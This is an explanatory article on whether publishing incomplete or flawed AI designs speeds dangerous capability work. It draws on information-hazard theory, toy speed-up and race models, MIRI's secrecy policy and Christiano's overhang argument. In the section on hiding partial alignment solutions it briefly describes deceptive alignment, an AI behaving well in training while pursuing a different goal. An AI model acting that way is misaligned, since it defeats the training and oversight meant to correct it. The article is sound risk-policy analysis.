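# Publishing incomplete or flawed designs for advanced AI systems: does it speed up dangerous work?

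## What an incomplete or flawed AI design is, and how publishing it could matter

A design for an artificial intelligence (AI) system describes how to build or train it: its architecture (the arrangement of its parts), its training method, or an algorithm it runs. Researchers constantly publish designs in papers, blog posts and code, and many don't work because they lack a part, contain a mistake or rest on a false idea. People who study the risks of advanced AI disagree about whether publishing such designs can still do harm, since a half-right idea may be all that a better-equipped reader needs.

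The disagreement is about capability research, meaning work that makes AI systems able to do more, as distinct from safety work. If a more capable system would be dangerous, a publication that brings it forward by a year gives other people a year less to prepare. Some researchers would keep even doubtful designs private for this reason, others would publish them, and others would decide case by case. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, lean towards the case-by-case view. In their framework, whether published AI research helps attackers or defenders more depends partly on whether outsiders would discover the same knowledge on their own.

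### Designs, weights, results and news

Training a model produces its weights, the learned numbers that determine what it does. A design differs from weights largely in the cost of getting from it to a working model. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025), a position paper on outside testing of commercial models, lists weights separately from training datasets and from "training details", meaning the algorithmic and engineering methods that a developer uses in training. It puts the cost of training a commercial model at tens of millions of dollars. Someone who obtains the weights avoids that cost, and when a developer releases open weights, which anyone can download and run, everyone avoids it. Someone who obtains only the design still needs compute (the computing power for training, testing and running AI systems) and staff with tacit knowledge, the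 practical skill that written descriptions do not convey and that people learn by doing or from each other.

A good design can lower the cost of training, though. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) uses the term "algorithmic secrets" for insights that let developers train powerful models with fewer resources or that unlock new abilities. It notes that commercial interests increasingly keep these insights unpublished.

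Test results are distinct from designs. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) treats them as hazardous information in their own right, because a result could demonstrate a new offensive technology to people who had not known of it. Some results reveal little more than that something is possible, as when a company announces what its system can do without disclosing the method. A paper often includes both a design and a table of results, and a rival may learn more from the table.

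The form of a release matters as well as its subject. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) gave a schematic relation between how openly researchers share a capability and how much skill it takes to reproduce it. The report left open whether anyone could say how much skill and compute a reader needs when given, for example, code or only pseudocode (a program outlined partly in ordinary language). A developer can also choose a staged release, publishing a model or its details in steps and watching for harm between them.

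### Three ways for a design to fail

An incomplete design lacks a part it needs to work. Suppose a researcher describes a memory that would let a language model keep notes over a project lasting months. The paper explains how to store and search the notes, and everything in it is correct. But the system does not work, because the researcher has found no way to train the model to choose what to write down.

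A buggy design has a sound main idea but contains an error that stops it from working well, or at all. Suppose a researcher proposes rewarding a model for each correct step in a long proof, and one term in the published formula has the wrong sign. Models trained with this formula get worse, but anyone who corrects the sign has a working method.

In a wrong design, the main idea does not do what its author believes. Suppose a paper reports that shuffling a model's layers at random during training teaches it to plan ahead, but the higher scores came from test questions that were accidentally included in the training data. Fixing a small mistake, such as a wrong plus or minus sign, would not make this design work.

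"Flawed" covers both buggy and wrong designs. "Repair" means that someone other than the author supplies the missing part or corrects the error.

Authors often cannot tell whether their method has a bug or is wrong altogether, because the experiment fails either way. A more skilled reader might see the difference in an afternoon, and the most skilled readers tend to work at the companies most able to use the corrected version.

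### Information hazards and partly false information

Much of the debate's vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk arising from the spread, or potential spread, of true information that could cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Bostrom set aside harm from false information, noting that many of its forms are obvious. Some AI safety researchers use the term more narrowly. Conjecture, an AI safety company, has an internal secrecy policy aimed at "infohazards" that hasten the arrival of artificial general intelligence, a system that would match people across most intellectual work. Conjecture's usage is closest to what Bostrom calls a development hazard, in which progress in a field leads to more powerful technology with harmful consequences, whether or not any particular rivalry is under way.

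It seems more sensible to apply the definition to each claim in a paper than to the design as a whole, because a literal reading excludes any design whose central claim is false. Every statement in the memory paper is true. The proof-reward paper combines a true idea with a false formula. The true idea is what Bostrom calls an idea hazard, a general idea that creates a risk without a detailed specification because a well-prepared developer can work out the details. A data hazard lies in the specifics, such as a blueprint. The bug makes the paper's blueprint unusable but doesn't affect the idea. Even the layer-shuffling paper might contain something that works, such as a piece of code that makes training faster.

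The author also has to decide whether to publish before knowing whether the design is right. Convergence Analysis' *What are information hazards?*, a 2020 post written for a group concerned with existential risk, stresses that a hazard is a risk of harm, not a guarantee of it, so a paper on a plausibly dangerous technology can create one even if the technology turns out to be safe. By the same reasoning, a design with a one in five chance of being right carries roughly a fifth of the danger of a correct design, plus any danger from the parts that are true.

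A commenter on that post asked whether several ideas could be hazardous only in combination. The reply was "yes, in a sense", with the qualification that it may be better to treat each piece as a hazard by itself, because the other pieces might turn up later. This seems right for AI designs, and it weakens the defence that a paper "doesn't work on its own", especially if the missing part is likely to appear. In a second post from the same month, Convergence Analysis advised anyone sharing only part of some information to consider whether readers could work out the rest. Bostrom observed that some hazards come from partial information and can be cured by telling people more. Completing an unfinished AI design would instead increase the danger, because the missing part is what makes it work.

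### How a flawed publication can act

Publishing such a design could matter most directly by giving readers a component they can use. A reader may reject the paper's main claim but still use a training trick, a dataset or a few hundred lines of code from it. This can happen with any of the three faults, and the reader doesn't have to fix the whole design first.

A publication can also show that a route is promising. Bostrom noted that the "mere demonstration" that something is possible, as with the nuclear bomb, can help others to replicate it. A design that has never worked demonstrates much less, but it may still demonstrate something. For example, if the memory paper showed that a model does far better when a person picks its notes for it, readers would learn that it is worth trying to make the model pick notes as well as a person does.

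Publishing a design can also draw attention and money to an area of research. Bostrom uses the term "attention hazard" for cases where pointing out a potent idea raises the risk even though the idea is already public, because it narrows the search for people who would otherwise face countless possibilities. How much attention a design gets depends heavily on who publishes it. An unknown author's claim to have found the next great advance will usually be ignored, even if it is correct, while the same claim in a leading scientist's keynote lecture may start several projects. Funders attracted by a fashionable but broken design may stay in the area after it fails, in which case the paper has sped up work that has little to do with its contents.

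Finally, a publication may be a false lead, an idea that others spend effort on and get nothing from. Bostrom's list includes a related problem, the information-burying hazard, in which irrelevant information makes relevant information harder to find. He counted the extra searching as a harm. But when the searchers are working toward something dangerous, wasting their time benefits everyone else. It is still a harm when safety researchers lose time on the same papers.

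### A simple model of the speed-up

These effects work in different directions, and the formula below helps show when one outweighs another. It calculates the counterfactual speed-up, which is how much earlier a capability arrives because of a publication. The inputs are invented for illustration, and nobody has measured the real values.

S = a·r·(T0 − T1) − a·(1 − r)·W

S is the expected speed-up in months, a is the chance that a capable group takes up the design, and r is the chance that the design is then repaired. T0 is when the capability would arrive through independent rediscovery, in which a second group finds the same thing without learning it from the first. T1 is when it arrives through the repaired design, and W is the number of months lost if the attempt fails. If nobody takes up the design, it adds nothing to S.

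Setting W at one month gives the following results for three imaginary publications.

| Publication | a | r | Months saved (T0 − T1) | Expected gain | Expected loss | S |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vague sketch | 0.05 | 0.2 | 12 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Nearly complete design | 0.6 | 0.7 | 6 | 2.52 | 0.18 | 2.34 |
| Popular wrong idea | 0.3 | 0.05 | 6 | 0.09 | 0.285 | about −0.2 |

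The vague sketch brings the capability forward by two or three days. The nearly complete design brings it forward by more than two months, about 29 times as much, even though it saves half as many months as the sketch when it succeeds. The popular wrong idea delays the capability by about six days.

Since a multiplies both terms, it affects only how much a publication speeds things up or slows them down, while r determines which of the two happens. With six months to gain and one month to lose, S is positive whenever r exceeds one in seven, about 14%. With twelve months to gain, the threshold falls to one in thirteen, about 8%. If the popular wrong idea actually has a 20% chance of repair, its S rises from −0.2 to +0.12. Because these thresholds are low, anyone who publishes a design to waste a competitor's time has to be very sure that it is bad.

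In a thread titled *The problem with infohazards as a concept*, commenters on the forum LessWrong argued over something close to the question of how high r realistically is. One side held that a few compact ideas generate most of a scientific field, and that working out their applications is then fairly straightforward, if laborious. On that view, a sound idea with a bug in it has a high r. The other side replied that putting a theory into practice is a large part of the achievement, perhaps the larger part, and cited steelmaking, where working methods were far ahead of theory. That would make r low for most sketches and put more of the danger in finished code.

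The same thread bears on T0 − T1. One commenter contrasted two inventions from Bell Labs. The inventors of the transistor worried throughout that an outside group would patent it first, and university laboratories such as Purdue's were working on semiconductors, so withholding the idea would have delayed it little. Claude Shannon's theory of information, the commenter said, surprised nearly everyone. Others objected that its practical uses, such as error-correcting codes, had to wait for digital computers, and that somebody would have found them soon after. The participants came closest to agreeing that the key question is whether people already recognise that there is a problem to solve. A design could save years by revealing a problem nobody had recognised, even if its own solution is wrong, while one that solves a problem every laboratory already knows about probably saves weeks.

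### What the model leaves out

The model probably overstates how much false leads delay progress. Any one group can bring a capability forward by repairing the design, but a month wasted by one group delays the capability only if that group would have got there first. If several rivals are taking different routes, the effective W could be close to zero. The model can also overstate the gain, because if everyone is waiting for more compute, having the design six months early may not bring the system forward by six months.

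In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom reasoned that a general rule of openness might weaken firms' incentive to pay for research but also spare them duplicated effort, and he could not say which effect would be larger. When a single developer chooses to be more open, the weaker incentive mostly does not arise, and he thought it plausible that progress would speed up, especially in theoretical work. An individual author who publishes a doubtful design is in the same position as that single developer.

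S does not include the benefits of publishing. A published design may help safety researchers study a kind of system before anyone builds it, or bring the author a correction that ends a fruitless project. Nonlinear, an incubator for projects aimed at the long-term future, summarises a formula that does include a benefit. In that formula, the value of a public statement about a catastrophic risk is the gain in survival probability from better preparation, minus the added risk from what bad actors learn. For the vague sketch above, S is about two and a half days, so publishing it could easily be the better choice if it saved safety researchers a few weeks on a problem that mattered.

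Averages also hide rare, very large effects. If a sketch has a one-in-a-thousand chance of bringing a dangerous system forward by five years, that chance raises S by only 0.06 months, or less than two days. It may still be most of the reason for concern, because harm need not be proportional to the number of months lost. Society might absorb the loss of a week without noticing, while losing five years could mean that no defence is ready.

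Small effects can also add up. A hundred sketches by different authors, each bringing the capability forward by 0.08 months, would together bring it forward by eight months if their effects simply summed. The actual total would be somewhat less because many of the sketches would suggest the same ideas, but an author who considers only their own paper will miss most of it.

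## The case for keeping even flawed designs private

Some alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend, think that almost nobody should publish ideas about how AI works. Leake (2024) argued for this view in *Please stop publishing ideas/insights/research about AI*, posted on LessWrong in May 2024. In Leake's view, safety depends on someone learning how to align a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, before someone else builds one without knowing how. An author should therefore ask whether a publication helps alignment more than it helps capability research. Leake thinks it almost never does, because building any superintelligence is easier than building an aligned one, and because far more people, with far more resources, work on capabilities.

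Leake wanted researchers to share ideas only in private, with alignment researchers they trust. Since nobody had built a good system for that, Leake advised most people to keep their ideas to themselves. The advice applied even to work that probably won't matter much, because the overall risk depends on many small contributions and each author can avoid adding one.

The case for withholding flawed designs rests on four claims. A partial idea may be the one others are missing. The people best able to use it have more staff and compute than the people working on safety. Authors can't reliably judge how wrong their own designs are. Nobody can take a design back once it is published.

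### The k-ideas model

A simple model of the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI) shows why publishing a fragment of a design might matter. Suppose AGI requires k ideas, and a team can start building only when it has all of them. Building then takes several months to a few years.

Say k is eight, the leading team finds two ideas a year, and its rival finds one. If both keep their ideas secret, the leader has all eight after four years and the rival after eight. If both publish everything and never duplicate each other's work, they find three ideas a year together, and both have all eight after two years and eight months. Publishing lets the leader start building 16 months earlier but eliminates its four-year lead, and the lost lead worries people who use this model even more. A team that is years ahead can pause to work on safety, or accept safety measures that make its system perform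 worse, but a team with no lead would let a less careful rival pass it by doing either. The speed-up S from the earlier formula includes the 16 months but not the lost lead.

How much time a rival saves when a single idea is published depends on how it searches. If the rival looks for ideas one after another, publishing any idea it lacks saves it a year. If it looks for all eight at once, it can't start building until it finds the last one. Suppose each idea takes four years to find on average, with the same chance of turning up in any month. An idea picked at random then has a one in eight chance of being the last found, and publishing that last idea at the outset saves four years on average. The expected saving is therefore six months, although seven times out of eight the publication makes no difference.

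People who use this model admit that secrecy gains nothing once someone else reinvents an idea or finds a better one. They conclude that the secrets most worth keeping concern how learning fundamentally works, because techniques go out of date quickly. A vague sketch of a fundamental idea would then be more sensitive to publish than a polished technique. The model also assumes a single list of necessary ideas. If several sets of ideas would work, few ideas are indispensable, and publishing one saves less time.

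### Would anyone use a partial idea?

Critics of Leake's post replied that ideas are plentiful and that capability researchers ignore most of them. They argued that laboratories lack knowledge of which ideas are correct, and that they get it from experiments. One critic pointed to the many clever deep learning schemes that turned out to be useless, including much of the work on Bayesian neural networks, which treat a network's weights as uncertain quantities.

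This probably holds for most sketches by unknown authors, but it depends on what a test costs. A laboratory will try very few ideas that each require a training run costing millions of dollars. But if a university group can test one by adjusting an existing model for less than $5,000, somebody may well do so, and the original author's failure to get it working offers little protection.

Leake argued that if a publication increases the danger, it hardly matters by how much. Critics objected that allowing no increase at all would rule out nearly everything, including most safety research. Their objection seems right when a publication has real benefits to weigh against the harm. But a flawed design for a more capable system may have almost no benefits, in which case even a small expected harm could be reason enough not to publish it.

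### The imbalance in staff and compute

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* put safety teams at under 5% of staff at each of five large AI companies, and under 1% at one of them. So if a published idea is useful for both safety and capabilities, many more people can use it for capabilities.

Capability researchers also have better tests. They can change a training method and see whether the model's error falls, whereas few benchmarks exist for many of the problems that safety researchers study. One of Leake's critics concluded that safety researchers therefore need outside comments more than capability researchers do. But capability researchers can also repair a flawed design more easily, because they can quickly check whether a correction works.

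The small size of the safety field also limits how much harm it can do by accident. *The Security Mindset, S-Risk and Publishing Prosaic Alignment Research*, a post that originally urged caution, quotes a model by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano with three quantities:

- A is the number of safety researchers as a share of all AI researchers, which Christiano put at 1% to 10%.
- B is how much safety researchers speed up capabilities by accident, compared with working on capabilities directly. Christiano's guess was 10%.
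- C is how many times worse it is to speed up capabilities by a month than it is good to speed up safety by a month. Christiano's guess was 10.

Each month of work by the safety field brings capabilities forward by A × B months. The harm as a share of the benefit is therefore A × B × C, or between 1% and 10%. A reply to Leake's post has a similar conclusion. If capability researchers outnumber safety researchers by more than ten to one, moving every safety researcher to capabilities would speed up capabilities work by less than 10%, while ending publication would halve the progress of safety research if it halved the field's productivity.

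Both calculations assume that safety researchers are about as good at capability work as anyone else. Defenders of withholding point to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers guide its training. They say this safety technique let OpenAI turn odd text predictors into a popular product, though critics doubt that it sped up progress much. The calculations are also a defense of safety research with side effects, not of flawed designs for more capable systems. For such a design, B is close to 100% and the safety benefit may be close to nothing.

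### Judging one's own design

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on alignment, thought it very hard to know which ideas might follow from an insight five or ten years later. Its *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* illustrated the difficulty with two examples from mathematics. Discovering interval arithmetic, which calculates upper and lower bounds on a result so that rounding errors can't go unnoticed, would not speed up ordinary computation. Probability theory can't classify pictures of cats by itself, but it was central to discovering the methods that can. Conjecture's policy likewise warns that it is usually unclear in advance which leaks would be serious.

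Uncertainty about a design's danger is a weaker reason for secrecy if authors tend to overestimate that danger. Neel Nanda, a safety researcher, objected to the *Security Mindset* post, arguing that newcomers wildly overestimate the harm their work could do and that the anxiety drives some of them away. The post's author later agreed, adding a note that they had been too new to the field to judge and that extreme caution had hurt their own progress. Beginners often overrate how new and important their ideas are, so they should probably assume that a design is less dangerous than it feels.

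The author originally proposed showing the work to someone more experienced first. Nanda replied that nervous people publish less when they feel they need a senior researcher's approval. That drawback seems too great for a beginner's exercise, but a private email seems a small burden for someone who seriously believes their design could make AI much more capable.

In the discussion of *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience*, Kwa roughly estimated the danger of sharing the team's ideas. The team had kept them private, mainly because Nate Soares of MIRI believed that his way of thinking could help capability researchers if it spread. Kwa gave a 15% chance that Soares's way of thinking was useful, and a 15% to 50% chance that it would then spread, depending on how freely the team talked. That put the danger at roughly 2.5% to 7.5%. Earlier, when Kwa had more confidence in some of the methods,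 the estimate of usefulness would have been 45% and the danger 7% to 22.5%. Kwa concluded that the team should have shared more.

The threefold drop came entirely from losing confidence in the ideas. An author who finds that a design is broken has the same reason to worry less, though some of the danger remains. Soares replied, "Most ideas don't work!" He thought it possible that he had ideas that could speed up capabilities, which is very different from being confident that any of them worked.

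### Publication is permanent

Publication can't be undone, so waiting leaves an author free to decide later. MIRI expected to be better at deciding what to release, and to whom, once it knew where its research led. Permanence matters more when several people have the same idea, because the least cautious of them decides for everyone whether it gets published. This problem is known as the unilateralist's curse.

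A reply to the *Security Mindset* post pointed out that almost any comment on the internet has irreversible consequences, so anyone who argues against publishing because it can't be undone must also show that the expected harm is large. This seems correct. Waiting also causes irreversible losses. MIRI acknowledged that the later it released something, the less time others would have to build on it, and the more likely they were to waste effort rediscovering it.

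Sharing a design with a limited group is a possible compromise, but critics of Leake's post doubted that a large group could keep secrets. A private community big enough to compete with the leading companies would also be big enough to attract leakers. One commenter proposed restricted posts that record who has read them and raise an alarm when someone reads too many, but another replied that a leaker could take screenshots. Secrecy is probably practical for one team or a few dozen colleagues, but much less so for a whole field.

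### Useful parts and public criticism

A flawed design can still contain a component that works, and this is more likely the more components it has. For example, if a design has ten separable components, each with an independent 3% chance of being useful elsewhere, the probability that at least one is useful is about 26%. A method can also be useful even if its designers are wrong about why it works. One of Leake's critics named batch normalisation and Adam, two standard tools for training neural networks, as insights that were right "for arguably the wrong reasons".

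Public criticism can also show readers how to repair a design. People who post a half-working method often want to find out what is wrong with it. If a skilled commenter replies that one term has the wrong sign, every reader gets the correction as soon as the author does.

Criticism that only shows a design is hopeless can also speed up progress, because capable groups stop wasting time on it. The popular wrong idea in the earlier table delayed the capability slightly. If public criticism doubles its chance of repair to 10% and halves the wasted time to half a month, S becomes slightly positive, at about 0.05 months.

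Most flawed designs never get careful attention, because finding an error in a stranger's work takes time and earns little credit. Private criticism gives the author most of the help that public criticism would, without giving everyone else the correction. That is a good reason to ask a trusted reader before publishing, at least when a design looks fixable.

### Hiding partial alignment solutions

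Some safety researchers would sometimes withhold an incomplete solution even if it did not advance capabilities. If someone found a method that solved a large part of the alignment problem, a well-funded company might wrongly conclude that it solved the whole problem and build a dangerous system before anyone found the missing part or persuaded the company that it was missing. For example, a method might perfectly specify what an AI should aim for but not address deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well during training while pursuing a different goal.

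Even a method that doesn't work at all could be dangerous if it gives a company false confidence. Publishing a clear account of the method's flaws alongside it may not help if the company doesn't believe that the part of the problem it misses exists. Many people don't believe that deceptive alignment exists, for example.

A stronger objection is that companies will build powerful systems whether or not they have a plausible solution, so hiding a partial one leaves them with less protection. The person who proposed withholding largely accepted this, but still worried that a company might expect to need a full solution only later and underestimate the system it already has. The critic added that a group that hides its partial results must eventually solve the whole problem alone, and that no safety organisation had nearly enough talent to do that. By the end of the exchange their positions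 were fairly close, and the proposer suggested only that some results should go to between five and twenty people first.

### MIRI's closed research

MIRI tried secrecy on a larger scale. In November 2018 it announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning results would stay inside the organisation unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because of a specific expected benefit to safety. In *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018), Axios called this the most extreme reaction it had seen to worries about dangerous research.

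MIRI had other reasons for secrecy besides the risk of helping capability research. Its researchers had noticed that they held back from ideas whose consequences they hadn't yet thought through, and they reported thinking more freely in closed meetings. MIRI also considered its early work too confused to be much use to outsiders. It expected secrecy to have substantial drawbacks, including less feedback and more difficulty recruiting staff and raising money, but still thought it would speed up its research overall.

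MIRI's main project was a search for new foundations for AI that people could understand and align. These would be an alternative to gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of weights used to train today's models. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed". He didn't know whether the team had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard or the theory was flawed. Some staff still hoped to rescue it. After about three years, the people who knew the work best could not tell whether their idea had fixable flaws or was fundamentally wrong. This supports the claim that authors are poor judges of their own designs.

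The failure is only weak evidence that secrecy slows research. MIRI didn't name secrecy as a cause, ambitious research often fails in the open too, and no other team was working on the same ideas in public for comparison. But Abram Demski, who left when MIRI closed its Agent Foundations team, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that secret research lacks the feedback public research gets and that this seems to slow it significantly, though he noted that some people at MIRI disagreed. In the discussion of *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience*, a commenter had heard that MIRI's confidentiality rules were fairly paralysing for some people, although the policy was meant to free researchers from worry.

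The loss of funding that MIRI feared doesn't seem to have happened, at least at first. In 2020 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy gave it $4.38 million, and MIRI skipped its winter fundraiser, partly because support had been strong.

The effect of the secrecy is harder to assess, because outsiders can't judge whether the unpublished work would have helped capability researchers. MIRI guessed in 2018 that most outsiders would see no practical use in the work. It also reasoned that its ideas would be less dangerous if deep learning was already close to AGI, because they would then have little time to influence capability research. Deep learning has produced most of the progress in AI since 2018, so the policy probably prevented little harm, although MIRI couldn't have known that at the time.

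The secrecy also kept the lessons of the failure from other alignment researchers. *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* says that in some research areas nobody really knows what MIRI tried, what worked or why the rest didn't. The people most likely to waste years repeating the failure are therefore the ones MIRI wanted to succeed, whereas a capability project might benefit from leaving its rivals to repeat a failure.

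## The case for publishing

People who favour publishing usually accept that an incomplete or flawed design could help others build a more capable system. They expect the help to be very small in most cases, and they think secrecy also does harm. Some of their arguments apply to designs, but others apply only to information about what existing systems can do and offer much less support for publishing a half-working idea.

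### One more idea

One publication should make little difference, because somebody else will probably soon have any good idea the field is ready for, and nobody gains much by reading a bad one.

Paul Christiano's *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023) gives an example of a very important method that most researchers ignored when it was public but only half-working. Within two months of OpenAI's release of the language model GPT-3 in 2020, several people independently discovered "chain of thought", in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering. People at OpenAI had discussed the technique before they trained GPT-3. It spread slowly at first, apparently because few people had access to the model and the technique didn't yet work very well.

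Progress also depends on compute, trained staff, money and customers. Christiano complained that people's claims about how much individual ideas, products or bursts of publicity will speed up AI add up to far more than 100% of the variation in its pace. Many developers are already going as fast as they can, so each new enthusiast speeds up progress less than the one before.

One commenter on Christiano's post agreed that the main question is what people would have tried anyway, but pointed out that nobody knows this in advance. Small effects from many authors also add up, as Leake argued.

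A bigger gap in the argument is that it doesn't cover an unusual idea that is sound but has a bug in it. Publishing a sound idea is fairly safe if many people are close to having it anyway, and publishing an idea that is simply wrong is fairly safe because it won't work. But few people are looking for the unusual idea, so it might otherwise take years to turn up, and a capable reader can fix the bug. Such designs are probably rare, but an author who has one may not be able to tell.

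Researchers also have less to gain from publishing a flawed design. Bostrom noted that researchers publish partly to show their skill to employers, and that this probably matters most to the most capable young researchers. A design that doesn't work presumably does less for a researcher's reputation, so the main benefit to the researcher is likely to be feedback.

### The overhang argument

Christiano also made the stronger claim that sharing information about what language models can do reduces risk even if it attracts more investment. He was explaining his advice to ARC Evals (now METR), a group that tests models for dangerous abilities. The information included tests, results and discussions of models' strengths and weaknesses, along with small improvements to agent design that were hard to separate from the results. An agent here is a language model combined with software that lets it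 plan, use tools and work through a task in steps.

Part of his reasoning concerns an "overhang", a stock of cheap improvements that nobody has made yet. It builds up and runs out as follows:

1. Companies spend billions of dollars on larger language models, but only millions on building good agents out of them.
2. With so few people working on agents, many cheap improvements go unmade. Meanwhile the underlying models get stronger.
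3. Agents eventually become valuable enough to attract serious money. Developers then make the cheap improvements all at once, using much stronger models, and capability jumps.
4. If people make those improvements earlier, capability rises sooner, but the later jump is smaller because only the harder improvements remain.

Christiano guessed that speeding up AI by one day through better agents would slow it by half a day later, though he was sympathetic to estimates from 0 to 0.9 days. He also guessed that a day when AI is very powerful is worth about two days now, and in many cases much more, because he thought stronger systems would give safety researchers realistic failures to study and push governments to act.

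The net benefit of a one-day speed-up, measured in present days, is g·v − 1, where g is the number of days given back and v is the value of each. If v is 2, the net benefit is zero when g is 0.5, a gain of 0.8 days when g is 0.9, and a loss of 0.6 days when g is 0.2. Christiano was therefore ambivalent about speeding up agents, and he strongly discouraged anyone from doing it deliberately to improve safety.

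The value of g also depends on the kind of research. Christiano pointed out that it must average zero across all forms of progress, since speeding up everything by a day brings everything forward by a day. He expected it to be higher in neglected areas and well below zero for improvements in computing hardware. Agents were fairly neglected in 2023, but developers have since invested heavily in them, so g is probably much lower for an agent design published today.

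Some people doubt that early progress slows later progress. One commenter argued that early work on agents would make developers better at building them once stronger models arrived. Christiano had heard similar claims about momentum and disagreed, though he admitted that the issue wasn't completely straightforward. Another commenter noted that the argument for early progress holds only if the next jump in capability isn't itself catastrophic.

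Under the overhang argument, publishing a flawed design helps only if somebody repairs it, because an easy improvement leaves the overhang only when somebody makes it. Repair is also when the design speeds up capabilities, so the benefit and the harm both scale with the chance of repair. An author therefore can't use the overhang argument to say that publishing is good because the design probably won't work.

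### Are agents a safer route?

Another reason Christiano worried less about improving agents was that they worked in steps people could read, and a better agent would let developers reach a given level of capability with a smaller, less opaque model.

Oliver Habryka, who helps run LessWrong, objected in the comments that developers would increasingly train agents end to end. They would reward a system for completing a whole task and let it work out how to do it, which would make its steps harder for people to follow. Christiano guessed that such training would make at most a marginal difference to performance. He also offered to bet that the advantage of using written reasoning and tools over answering immediately would grow.

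Both forecasts now look partly right. Written reasoning and tools have become much more important, as Christiano expected, but reinforcement learning on long tasks has also become central to how the leading companies train their models. That weakens the safety argument for publishing agent designs. It has less effect on the argument for publishing test results, which Habryka thought was still good overall.

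### Telling rivals how far ahead you are

Christiano supports publishing test results mainly because he thinks it is dangerous to be surprised by what a model can do. Developers who underestimate a model take too few precautions, and governments are slow to respond to abilities they don't know about. People who build models already have a good sense of what the models can do, so publishing results mostly informs everyone else. His "wild guess" was that the benefits were five to ten times as large as the harm from faster AI development.

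But results also show rivals where they stand relative to each other. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) modelled the effect of this knowledge in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. An earlier version, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, described the same race in terms of AI.

Two states compete to deploy a powerful technology. Each has a capability x and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1, and its performance is k = x − s, so safety costs speed. The chance that state 1 wins is:

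P = e^(m·k1) / (e^(m·k1) + e^(m·k2))

The winner then deploys the technology. It works safely with probability s, and otherwise causes a disaster that hits both states.

The race's decisiveness, m, is how much a small lead in performance improves the chance of winning. With a lead of 0.1, the leader wins about 52% of the time if m is 1, 65% if m is 6 and 99% if m is 50. Emery-Xu and colleagues associate low decisiveness with searching through many ideas, where luck matters a lot, and high decisiveness with improving an existing technology.

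When capabilities become public, states that learn they are far apart compete less, but states that learn they are close cut safety to get ahead. If decisiveness is low, cutting safety barely improves the odds of winning, so even close rivals have little reason to do it. Public knowledge then makes the race safer than it would be if each state knew only its own capability. If decisiveness is high, a small sacrifice of safety can win the race, and the danger from close rivals outweighs the benefit of less competition between distant ones. For one choice of the other parameters, public knowledge began to make the race more dangerous at a decisiveness of m = 6.

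A close race can be very dangerous in the extreme case where the slightest lead decides the winner. In that case, the leader's safety level is its lead in capability divided by a number measuring how much a state minds its rival winning. If that number is 0.9, a lead of 0.45 gives a 50% chance of disaster, while a lead of 0.09 gives a 90% chance.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the two effects with Cold War races. The launch of Sputnik in 1957 showed that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead, so the United States sped up its delayed satellite programme and launched its own satellite four months later. Soviet leaders also boasted about their long-range missiles but kept the real numbers secret. The United States believed it was far behind and built quickly, and by 1961 it had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's four. These few chosen cases show that both effects can happen, but they are weak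 evidence of which is more common.

It isn't clear how decisive the AI race is. Leading developers mostly refine similar methods, which suggests it is fairly decisive, but a race that depended on finding a new kind of design would be closer to the low end of the scale.

The model also covers only knowledge of capabilities. Publishing a design changes capabilities, and will often help the laggard more than the leader, who may already have something as good. In the extreme case above, a design that narrowed the gap from 0.45 to 0.09 would raise the chance of disaster from 50% to 90%. The finding that public knowledge can make a race safer therefore does not support publishing designs.

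Sharing designs can make a race less intense if the leader gets something in return. *The IAEA Solution* models a pact in which a leader shares technical discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology. If the leader published those discoveries, it would have nothing to offer in exchange for that agreement.

*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) examines a more limited kind of openness, in which a laboratory finds proof that its model has a dangerous ability and must decide whether to warn people. In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. The disclosure helped defenders, but competitors also learned that Anthropic had a model with this ability. Ding found no proof that this changed OpenAI's plans. However, OpenAI reported starting work on the Navier–Stokes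 problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

In Ding's model, laboratories with the most valuable leads keep quiet more often because they lose most if a rival speeds up. Rewarding laboratories for warnings can make rivals speed up more often. As long as a rival responds to only some warnings, doubling the private benefit of reporting doubles both the number of warnings and the chance that each one makes the rival speed up, so the rival speeds up four times as often. Even so, if a laboratory's only reason to warn is to reduce the risk of a shared accident, its warnings lower that risk overall. Adding a confidential channel makes rivals react less to each public warning.

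This supports Christiano's view for findings that defenders can act on, but a flawed design for a more capable system rarely gives them anything to fix.

### Outside criticism and oversight

Secrecy also keeps out people who might notice a mistake. Bostrom suggested that safety work gains more from outsiders than capability work does. Developers get objective feedback about whether a system is capable, but can more easily fool themselves about whether it is safe. Outsiders also tend to have less money at stake.

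Safety researchers can also miss things if they stop talking to each other. One of Christiano's commenters said that some people had expected agents like AutoGPT, an early program that let a language model pursue goals by itself, but that many people concerned about alignment seemed surprised. The commenter worried that secrecy policies would make such surprises more common while capability researchers kept talking openly.

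The argument about oversight is strongest when a company is close to building AGI. If it trains the system in secret, a few executives and officials make decisions that affect everyone, and nobody else can object in time. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that racing encourages secrecy, which makes public debate about the risks harder. Secrecy may also fail to keep information from rivals. Soviet spies learned about the atomic bomb while the Manhattan Project was hiding it from most of Congress. Some advocates of openness therefore want companies to give thousands of outside researchers monitored access to the models the companies use internally.

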